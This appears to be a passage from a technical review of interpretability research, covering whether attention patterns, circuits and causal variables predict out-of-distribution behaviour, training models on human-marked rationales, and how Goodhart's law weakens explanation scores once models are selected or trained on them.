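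| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had already trained and tested similar models would learn more from the training settings than from the attention patterns. When the settings were new, they had almost no predictive value, while the attention patterns kept much of theirs. Only six combinations contained both kinds of model, so the results in the second column are less certain than those in the first.

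The researchers repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question correctly, a model must move "does", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary would move "doesn't" instead. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause, so both rules gave the same question. Here the forecast relied on heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary.

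Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 per cent followed the correct rule on new sentences. Those models made up 85 per cent of all the models that followed it. These figures imply that about 40 per cent of the models without the head also followed the rule. Roughly two-thirds of all the models did so, so knowing whether a model had the head improved the forecast only modestly. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings could not have served as a baseline.

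Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that attention analysis currently meets none of these standards. The bracket results are evidence that attention analysis can be predictive, but they come from tiny models and tasks with known rules. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

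Li and colleagues then tested whether the bracket models needed their attention patterns to apply the nesting rule. They made every head spread its attention evenly over the earlier positions, which removed the patterns but left the rest of the network unchanged.

The effect depended on the type of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket of the string is itself a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. After the change, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected if the heads helped apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more, so although the presence of these heads predicted that a model would apply the rule, the heads made it do so less consistently.

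This result applies to heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on in-distribution strings attended to violations on the new ones instead. When the researchers classified heads by their in-distribution behaviour, which is all the forecast uses, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. In the question models, removing the predictive heads' patterns changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads predicted the rule without noticeably helping or hindering it.

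A head can predict a rule without causing it if the same training process tends to produce both. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach with genetic studies that have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. The link is useful for prediction, but dyeing someone's hair would not change how well painkillers work. A developer who trained a model to have sign-matching heads could likewise produce the heads without the rule, or even weaken the rule, so a score based on these heads could easily become unreliable if developers optimised it.

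The experiment also shows a limit of causal tests. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. A developer who tested the heads only on familiar strings could have concluded that they hardly mattered.

### Circuits in image classifiers

Banerjee and colleagues ranked 48 image classifiers by the circuit score introduced earlier. The classifiers combined four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. The score compares circuits from different kinds of image:

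score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

On PACS, a dataset of objects in four visual styles, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style the models had not seen. The best of three existing measures reached 0.58. These measures compare models' activations instead of their circuits, and Banerjee and colleagues argue that they cannot distinguish two networks that produce the same activations in different ways, even though one of the networks may fail when the style changes.

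They also prove a bound on how often the score ranks two models wrongly because it uses only a sample of image styles. If m is the difference between the models' long-run average scores, σ² is the variance of that difference between styles, and M is the number of styles sampled, then

probability of a wrong order ≤ σ²/(M m²)

The bound falls as M grows, but holding out one PACS style leaves only three. A "wrong" ranking here is one that differs from the order of the models' long-run average scores, not the order of their accuracies. To connect the two orders, the researchers assume that a model with higher out-of-distribution accuracy always has a higher average score. Their evidence is the observed correlation, which is strong but not the perfect agreement the assumption requires.

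The 48 models also differ in many ways. Banerjee and colleagues expect the score to differ more between models trained with different methods than between models trained with similar ones. Choosing among several runs of the same network could therefore be harder than the correlation of 0.88 suggests.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, applied a related idea to one language model, Gemma 2 2B, as it added numbers of one to eight digits. The model used noticeably different circuits depending on whether the first or second number was longer. Its accuracy on the two kinds of problem sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. This links inconsistent circuits with inconsistent performance, but it isn't a prediction about unfamiliar data, because Sun extracted the circuit for each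 kind of problem from problems of that kind.

### Predicting whether a single answer is correct

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether one model's answer to a particular input would be correct. They mainly studied the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A good predictor of this kind could help an operator choose which answers to check, but it does not rank models.

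Both methods start with an account of how the model solves a task. For example, when the model decides whether a price lies between two limits, the account might be that it checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, then combines the two results. These intermediate results are called causal variables. To locate one inside the network, the researchers look for a part of the activations that, when copied from one input to another, changes the answer as the account predicts.

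Counterfactual simulation then tests whether the model has computed the variable properly for a new input. The researchers copy the relevant part of the activations from the new input into the model while it processes k other inputs, all of which it normally answers correctly. In the simplest version, the score is the proportion of these runs that give the output the account predicts:

score = (number of runs with the predicted output)/k

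If the score is low, the model has probably not used its usual method on the new input, and its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Value probing takes less compute because it does not require these extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same part of the activations, using only inputs that the model answered correctly. If the classifier is unsure of the value for a new input, the method predicts that the model will answer incorrectly.

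They compared these methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the words in its answer, and with correctness probes. A correctness probe learns to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right, without any account of how the model solves the task. Unlike the two new methods, it needs examples of wrong answers for training.

Besides the price task, the tests included picking out the name that is not repeated in a sentence, naming the country of a city, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. In the fifth task, the model was told to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and an answer was correct if it did not reveal which book a passage came from. The researchers created ten shifted settings by changing details that should not affect how the model solves the task. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The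 table gives the AUROC for six of the settings and uses the best version of the confidence score in each row.

| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe, last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Names, Chinese instead of American | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Cities, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
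| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent. The correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.955 on ordinary price questions but only 0.627 when the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.907 on the ordinary questions, so a developer who had tested only on familiar inputs would have preferred the probe.

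Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence depended on the size of the shift. In the city task, the prompt included two examples from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89 per cent, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted errors about equally well (AUROC 0.933 and 0.932). With cities in Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72 per cent and confidence's AUROC fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931.

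Of the five tasks, the Harry Potter task is the closest to safe behaviour, because the model has to withhold something it knows. The evidence for counterfactual simulation is weaker on this task. Confidence was clearly better than counterfactual simulation with longer passages, and counterfactual simulation's small advantage with reworded prompts was within the margin of error.

### Whether a predictor has to be causal

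Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. This seems to conflict with the results from the bracket models, but the two studies test different kinds of prediction. Huang and colleagues follow one model as its inputs change. A feature the model does not use may accompany correct answers on familiar inputs by coincidence, and may stop doing so when the inputs change. Li and colleagues compare many models trained on the same data. Across these models, a feature can predict which rule a model has learned, even if the rule does not depend on the feature, because training tends to produce both.

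Features that causally affect a model's answers may not predict whether those answers are correct. Huang and colleagues found features in the model's earlier layers that had strong effects on its answers but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these features easily, whether or not it then answers correctly. A developer who only wants a forecast can therefore use whatever predicts best on held-out cases.

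### What the developer has to know in advance

The methods also differ in how much they require of a developer. To use an attribution factor, a developer needs to suspect a particular shortcut, express it as a formula and have some inputs from the new domain. The factors that worked for Singhal and colleagues could rank other models of the same architecture in the same domain, but a developer would need to devise a new factor for a different domain.

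Researchers can find hierarchical heads without any data from the new domain. However, Li and colleagues knew the two candidate rules, so they knew what kind of pattern to look for. Even then, 18 of the one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. Those models judged the strings by their first bracket, which no model did on familiar strings. The general attention statistics require less insight into the task, but they need a predictor trained on many models whose out-of-distribution behaviour is already known. The bracket results suggest that such a predictor can work for new training settings on the same task.

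Counterfactual simulation requires the most knowledge, because the developer needs an account of how the model solves the task and has to locate its variables in the model's activations. A partial account can be enough, as with the exam questions, where the researchers knew how the model handles the multiple-choice format but not how it works out the answers. On ordinary exam questions, though, confidence was slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). The shifts in these experiments also left the correct method of solving each task unchanged, so the approach was not tested in settings that require a different method.

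For the pneumonia classifiers, a factor could measure attribution to the metal token, but only if the developer already suspected the token. Counterfactual simulation would require an account of how a network recognises pneumonia, which would be much harder to produce than one for comparing prices. General statistics of a network's internal activity would not require anyone to suspect the token, but to learn which statistics matter, the developer would need many earlier classifiers and a record of how each performed at other hospitals.

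## Training models to rely on the marked evidence

A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on the metal token on the X-rays can use right-reasons training to discourage this. The agreement score should then improve because the training targets that score, so only behavioural tests can show whether the model's behaviour has improved too.

### The right-reasons loss

Ross and colleagues start from a simple condition. If a feature is irrelevant, a small change in it should not change the output, so the gradient for that feature should be zero. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives to class k, let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let R be the rationale. The researchers square the gradients outside R and add them to the usual loss. For one input, this gives

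loss = −Σₖ yₖ ln pₖ + λ₁ Σ (∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ ln pₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where the middle sum runs over the features i outside R.

The term with yₖ is the prediction loss, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The term with λ₁ is the penalty for wrong reasons, which grows when the model responds to features outside the rationale. The term with λ₂ is weight decay on the network's weights θⱼ. In practice, people mark the irrelevant features, and an input without marks has no λ₁ penalty.

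The loss does not reward large gradients inside the rationale, because an obvious lesion can have a very small gradient and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

The logarithms matter because training makes a model confident. With two classes, let p be the probability of one class and z the score from which the model computes it, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient of the probability is then

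∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) ∂z/∂xᵢ

while the gradient in the penalty is

∂/∂xᵢ [ln p + ln(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) ∂z/∂xᵢ

At p = 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so a penalty on the probability would almost vanish even if z depended heavily on the token. With logarithms, the factor 1 − 2p is −0.98, so the penalty stays at nearly full strength. It vanishes only at p = 0.5, where the model gives both classes equal probability. Ross and colleagues found that the version with logarithms worked best.

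Accuracy on held-out data, the usual guide for choosing a setting such as λ₁, does not help here because those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, a tenfold mismatch between the two did little harm, but a much larger λ₁ made the prediction loss negligible, and the model did no better than random guessing.

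### Decoy digits

The best-known test of the loss, Decoy MNIST, places a small grey square in a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images but 55 per cent on the test images, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on ordinary digits. When the researchers penalised gradients inside the squares, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

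They obtained a similar result with tabular data. They added four flower measurements to medical data on breast tumours, so that the flower measurements also predicted the diagnosis. The network's accuracy averaged 92 per cent, but it fell to 81 per cent when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After right-reasons training, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

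A third experiment used tiny coloured images that could be classified correctly by either of two rules, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels at the top. Networks always learned the corner rule, but penalising them for relying on the corners made them learn the other one. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5 per cent of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images.

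These are clear successes, and the studies measured behaviour as well as attributions. The cases were favourable, though, because the researchers knew exactly which features provided the shortcut, and the remaining features were enough to do the task.

Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no annotation. They trained a network, marked the features where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty on those features. Repeating this produces a series of models that rely on different evidence, and an expert can choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the ordinary accuracy, but some later ones used the squares again.

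### Flat at the training points

A gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to an input. The squares in Decoy MNIST have just ten shades in training, so a network's output could stay constant around each shade and change sharply between them. Every penalised gradient would then be zero, yet the network could still use the shade to predict the digit. The penalty does not rule this out, although Ross and colleagues' networks evidently did not do it.

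*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this failure in a small network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. The gradient penalty made the network insensitive to the irrelevant feature at the training points, but the decision boundary curved between them. The boundary straightened only when training also used strong weight decay, which smooths the whole function and can reduce accuracy. The paper also proves, for a simpler type of model, that the penalty works away from the training points only if the function is smooth enough.

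Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway:

loss(x) + α × (largest loss when each irrelevant feature of x changes by at most κ)

This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacker may alter only the irrelevant features. It covers a range of values instead of a single point, but it becomes less effective when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the correct answer exactly, and one relevant feature equals it plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the best linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.09 for 100, because the model can recover the shortcut by averaging its many noisy copies. Heo and colleagues got the best results by combining both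 approaches, which cut error rates by 20 to 90 per cent compared with the best earlier method.

### Changing the input or the representation

Other methods use the rationale without computing any attributions. In foreground-only training, the developer removes or scrambles everything outside the rationale and trains the model to give the right answer from what remains. If x̃ is the altered input, the loss can be

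loss(x) + λ loss(x̃)

or the developer can train on the altered inputs alone. In the second case the model never sees the shortcut during training, but it also never learns what to do with the rest of a normal image.

ActDiff, which Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, introduced, compares the network's internal representations of the two versions:

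loss(x) + λ ‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖

Here h is a layer near the end of the network, and x̃ is the image with the pixels outside the rationale shuffled. If h(x) and h(x̃) are identical, the rest of the network computes the same answer from both, so shuffling the background cannot change the answer. The gradient penalty requires only that the answer be insensitive to tiny changes.

The same study tested the right-reasons loss and GradMask, a variant for two classes. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores, taken before the network turns them into probabilities, so the strength of the penalty does not depend on how confident the network is.

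### Pneumonia X-rays with a view shortcut

Viviano and colleagues asked whether training that improves generalisation also moves attributions onto the marked evidence. They began with artificial images containing one or two crosses. A box in one of two corners also indicated the class, but its position was reversed in the test images. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of images from different classes wrongly. The methods that used the marked evidence prevented this, although training with the two gradient penalties was unstable. Across training runs, networks whose attributions overlapped more with the crosses also had a higher AUROC.

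The pattern was different for real X-rays. In one task, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, either front to back or back to front. In the training data, 90 per cent of the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from one direction, and in the test data most were X-rayed from the other. The rationales were boxes marking the signs of pneumonia. The table shows averages over ten runs, with overlap measured by IoU. The last column is for networks trained and tested on data in which the direction gave no information.

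| Training | AUROC, shortcut reversed | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, plain gradients | AUROC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled background only | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Right-reasons loss | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

ActDiff improved the AUROC most, but its overlap fell under both attribution methods. GradMask had the best overlap with plain gradients, the measure closest to what it optimises. GradMask's AUROC rose from 0.20 to 0.49, so it no longer tended to rank patients in the wrong order, but it detected pneumonia no better than chance. A developer who chose between these networks by overlap would have picked GradMask over ActDiff.

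All the overlaps are low, so the drop from 0.05 to 0.02 is small in absolute terms. ActDiff also reduced the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60 on data without the shortcut. A developer who does not know whether a shortcut exists cannot tell which column applies.

In another task, the network had to detect enlarged hearts, and the shortcut was the hospital system that supplied the image. The rationale was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where images from the two systems differed visibly. Two methods improved both overlap and performance. ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73 and the overlap from 0.33 to 0.58, and GradMask raised them to 0.74 and 0.50. But training on shuffled backgrounds had the highest AUROC, 0.77, with an overlap of only 0.38. All three stayed well below the 0.93 that an ordinary network reached when the hospital system was unrelated to the diagnosis. Across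 all runs, overlap and AUROC were positively correlated only on the artificial images.

One likely reason is that the shortcuts in the X-rays extended into the marked region. The direction of the beam changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a shortcut inside the marked region. They also caution that they tested small datasets with unusually large shifts.

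### Three shortcuts in pictures of clothing

In a newer study, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) systematically varied the kind of shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to identify the garment, with its outline as the rationale. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. In the shifted test set, it matched only at the chance rate of 10 per cent, because there were ten types of garment.

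They compared foreground-only training with two objectives that act on attributions. One penalises attribution outside the garment. When the attributions sum to 1, this penalty equals 1 minus the importance mass, so training directly optimises an agreement score. The other rewards similarity between the attribution map and the outline. Both objectives used plain gradients as the attributions during training.

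The objectives that act on attributions raised average importance mass by up to 14 percentage points, but average accuracy on shifted data by at most 1.6 points. Foreground-only training raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points but increased importance mass less. Accuracy improved most when the shortcut was strong and separate from the garment, as with the square and the backgrounds.

To check what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. Foreground-only training most reliably increased garment accuracy relative to shortcut accuracy. The attribution objectives had smaller and less consistent effects. This test does not depend on any explanation method, so it is stronger evidence about behaviour than importance mass.

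The tint was an exception because it also covers the garment, so removing the background does not remove it. Foreground-only training therefore helped less, and the attribution objectives compared more favourably with it, although their gains were still small and inconsistent.

The higher agreement also transferred poorly between explanation methods. The researchers computed importance mass with six methods. It rose most clearly for plain gradients, integrated gradients and one other related method, and less clearly and consistently for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the input. A developer who measures agreement using the same explanation method as in training will therefore tend to overestimate the change.

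All these figures depend on how the researchers chose the penalty weights. For the main comparison, they tried five weights per objective and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test images. A developer without shifted data cannot do this. Keeping the best of five also favours lucky results, so the true gains are probably smaller than those reported, and a gain of 1.6 points is small enough for this bias to matter. Viviano and colleagues likewise tuned their methods on images in which the shortcut was reversed. Ross and colleagues' rule of balancing the two losses does not need such data.

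Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness. They altered pixels, starting with those an explanation ranked as most important, and checked how soon the prediction changed. They then repeated the test starting with the least important pixels. If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly in the first test and slowly in the second. In some cases, faithfulness fell while other measures improved. With the strongest background shortcut, foreground-only training made the convolutional network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but all six explanation methods became less faithful. With the strongest corner square, a combination of objectives improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and importance mass, but faithfulness fell. The researchers suggest that training had shifted the explanation towards the garment more than it had shifted the model's behaviour.

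They do not conclude that attribution objectives are useless, and they point to work on images of cracks in materials, where the target explanation came from the physical stress around the crack's tip. A rationale based on the process that generates the data may be a better guide than an outline that merely looks right to a person.

### Marked words in reviews

The most favourable broad evidence comes from text, where the rationales are marked words such as "dreadful" in a negative review. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to judge whether short film reviews were positive, with an added loss that penalised attributions that differed from the marked words. They then tested it on other kinds of reviews. They also trained a model to judge whether one sentence entails another and tested it on a second collection of sentence pairs.

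Performance hardly changed on familiar reviews but sometimes improved a great deal on unfamiliar data. With one combination of attribution method and loss, accuracy on long film reviews rose from 89.8 to 95.5 per cent. With another, the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 46.2 to 54.2 on the new entailment data. The researchers also found that an hour spent marking rationales could improve performance on unfamiliar data more than an hour spent labelling extra examples. On the long reviews, a general list of emotional words worked about as well as individual annotations, reaching 95.8 per cent accuracy.

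The results depended heavily on the attribution method and loss used. Across 18 combinations of the two, accuracy on the long reviews ranged from 74.7 to 96.7 per cent. The combination with the best entailment score, 55.3, reduced accuracy to 84.5 per cent. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the ordinary model's accuracy on the long reviews varied widely between runs.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, examined whether such gains come from greater reliance on the marked words. They trained the same kind of model on the same short reviews, with 15 runs per method. Their agreement score is the probability, in per cent, that a marked word receives more attribution than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance.

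They compared two ways of training. Joint training minimises the prediction loss plus a weighted explanation loss, as in the earlier study. Constrained training minimises the prediction loss while keeping the explanation loss close to its lowest possible value. They guided some models through the attention weights of the top layer, and others through attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They did not train any models with DecompX, which also follows the words' contributions through the whole network. The first three columns of figures in the table are agreement scores on short reviews, and the last two are F1 scores on unfamiliar reviews.

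| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Constrained, attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 92.4 | 89.2 |

Joint training more than doubled the agreement score of top-layer attention but left the other two scores unchanged. The researchers then computed agreement at every layer and found that only the top layer had changed. The model had learned to produce the right attention pattern where the loss measured it, without relying more on the marked words. Its performance on unfamiliar reviews still improved slightly.

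Constrained training through rollout made the model rely on the marked words, since agreement rose for every method. But performance fell on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews, apparently because the model needed words that the annotations left out. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that reliance on the marked words does not explain the improvement from joint training. The extra loss seems to prevent some of the runs that generalise badly. This helps a developer who trains only one model, but an agreement score does not measure it.

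### Irrelevant cues in question answering

Researchers had earlier reached a similar conclusion about models that answer questions about pictures. These models often ignore the picture and give the answer that was most common in training for that type of question. VQA-CPv2, a standard test, exposes this by changing which answers are common between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train a model so that the image regions people marked as relevant affect its answers most. Both had improved accuracy on this test by eight to ten percentage points.

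Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately wrong cues. Test accuracy was 40.1 per cent without cues. With proper cues, it was 48.2 per cent for HINT and 49.1 per cent for SCR. When the researchers swapped the labels for relevant and irrelevant regions, accuracy was 48.0 and 49.2 per cent. Random cues gave almost the same results, even when they changed on every pass through the data.

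In all these versions, accuracy on the training data fell from 84 per cent to between 70 and 76. The researchers suspected that the extra loss simply weakened the model's memory of common answers. To test this, they dropped the cues and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, correct or not, towards zero. This reached 48.9 per cent accuracy. On a dataset where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR reduced accuracy by about three points, as one would expect if they worked by weakening that memory.

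Proper cues had some effect on attributions. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones more often than with wrong cues, but still in only 30 per cent of correct answers for HINT and 20 per cent for SCR. Accuracy was no higher with proper cues than with wrong ones.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, dispute how much such experiments reveal about the methods. These models receive features from an object detector instead of the raw picture, and the detector may miss or misidentify the relevant object. In that case, training a model to rely on the marked region cannot help. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when the features contain the relevant information.

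### Agreement and faithfulness

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that does depend on proper cues. It combines four objectives: the two attribution objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested, foreground-only training, and a requirement that the model be uncertain when the marked objects are missing. On questions about computer-generated scenes, the combination raised accuracy on shifted data from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent. When random cues replaced the human annotations, accuracy fell to 33.3 per cent.

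The table shows how each objective affects both accuracy on shifted data and agreement. Agreement is the rank correlation between attributions and human marks, times 100.

| Training | Accuracy, shifted data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Penalise attribution outside the rationale | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Match attribution to the rationale | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Answer from marked objects only | 40.9 | 16.3 |
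| Answer from random objects only | 39.1 | 17.3 |
| Uncertainty without marked objects | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| All four objectives that use the rationale | 43.8 | 22.7 |

Matching attributions to the rationale worked as well here as foreground-only training did, unlike in the clothing experiments. This is possibly because these models take whole objects as features, so an attribution may correspond more closely to a piece of evidence than a single pixel's gradient does. Even so, the most accurate model had a lower agreement score than the ordinary model.

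Ying and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.14 between average agreement and accuracy across all their models on this dataset. They then sorted four million individual predictions by the faithfulness of their explanations. Predictions with the most faithful explanations were right about 90 per cent of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5 per cent of the time when it was lowest. For predictions with the least faithful explanations, agreement had essentially no relationship with correctness.

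This supports the view that agreement is informative only when explanations are faithful. However, it is a correlation between single predictions, and the researchers note that it need not be causal. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) apply a related idea in training in *REFER*. Their model selects the words on which it bases its answer, and the loss rewards selections that both match human highlights and determine the prediction. They report better accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text.

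Ying and colleagues also tested whether three measures of right reasoning help predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. The measures, which they computed by altering the input, were accuracy when the model sees only the marked objects, stability when unmarked objects change, and uncertainty when the marked objects are missing. They fitted each predictor on 90 models and tested it on ten others. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the three measures gave 0.852, and adding agreement and faithfulness instead gave 0.861. Only the model's average confidence helped, raising the correlation to 0.907, and it did not help for a second type of model.

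These measures therefore had no value beyond a number the developer already has. The set included models trained to optimise some of these measures, so the result does not show how well the measures would have predicted behaviour if no model had been trained on them.

### Consistent explanations across locations

Some explanation-based training does not need people to mark the evidence. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, used data from several known sources, such as wildlife cameras at different locations. They reasoned that a model should recognise a coyote by the same evidence at every location, so its explanations should be consistent.

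No two locations have matching photographs, so the researchers compare mixtures. They take two images x and x′ of the same kind of animal from different locations and blend them in the proportions τ and 1 − τ. They then compute an attribution map g for the blend and compare it with the same blend of the two separate maps:

loss = prediction loss + λ × distance between g(τx + (1 − τ)x′) and τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′) + γ(Σ|gᵢ(x)| + Σ|gᵢ(x′)|)

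A model could satisfy the consistency term by spreading attribution evenly over every image. The term with γ discourages this by making the maps sparse.

The researchers trained models on wildlife photographs from three of the four locations in the Terra Incognita data set and tested them on the fourth. Their method averaged 53.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.1 for ordinary training and 47.9 for the best of four other methods. The gain varied from 14 percentage points at one location to 0.2 at another. On a second collection of photographs, accuracy rose from 77.5 to 79.5 per cent. The researchers took the figures for ordinary training from an earlier study instead of training those models themselves, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

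This is one of the largest improvements from training on explanations, but the method does not optimise agreement with human evidence. It also requires data from several sources, which give the model information about what varies between them. The X-ray developer would need to know which hospital each image came from, and the method could help only if the evidence for pneumonia varied less between hospitals than the shortcut did.

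The researchers also tested the two parts of the loss separately on the second collection, holding out one of its four sources. Their inconsistency score is the distance from the formula, measured on images from the held-out source and scaled so that ordinary training scores 1.

| Training | Inconsistency of explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 74.6% |
| Consistency only | 0.91 | 78.1% |
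| Sparsity only | 0.36 | 71.2% |
| Both | 0.77 | 80.2% |

Training for sparsity alone gave by far the most consistent explanations but the lowest accuracy. The sparsity term shrinks all the attributions, and the distance between two maps with small values is small whatever they show, which probably explains the high consistency. A developer who chose among these four models by the consistency of their explanations would have picked the least accurate one.

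## Why a score predicts less once models are selected or trained on it

An explanation score can predict behaviour among ordinary models but stop predicting it once developers optimise for the score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

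Selecting models on a score, or training them on it, makes the score a weaker predictor of behaviour. Selection only affects which model the developer uses, but training changes the models themselves, so it can also change the relationship between their scores and their behaviour.

### The best of 100 models

Suppose a developer has 100 finished models with similar test accuracy and deploys the one with the best explanation score. Let S be a model's score and B the safety of its behaviour, both measured in standard deviations from the average model. Assume that S and B are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. Then

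B = 0.3 S + 0.954 Z

where Z stands for everything that affects safety but not the score. Z is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the factor 0.954 is √(1 − 0.3²).

The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen model is expected to be 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75 standard deviations safer than average. If the developer could measure safety directly and select on it, the gain would be 2.51 standard deviations. Selecting by score does not affect Z, which accounts for most of the variation in safety, so the chosen model still has about a 22 per cent chance of being less safe than average, compared with 50 per cent for a model picked at random.

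The score is less useful for comparing the models near the top. Among the top tenth by score, the variance of S is only 0.169, while safety varies almost as much as it did among all the models. The correlation within this group is

0.3 × √0.169 / √(0.09 × 0.169 + 0.91) ≈ 0.13

Of two models chosen at random, the one with the higher score is safer about 60 per cent of the time. If both come from the top-scoring tenth, this falls to about 54 per cent. Even if the correlation between score and safety were 0.88 across all models, about as strong as the one Banerjee and colleagues found for circuits, it would be only 0.61 within the top tenth.

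*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect regressional Goodhart and compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. It is the mildest form of the problem, because a developer who knows the correlation can correct for it by expecting a gain of 0.75 instead of 2.51.

### What the calculation assumes

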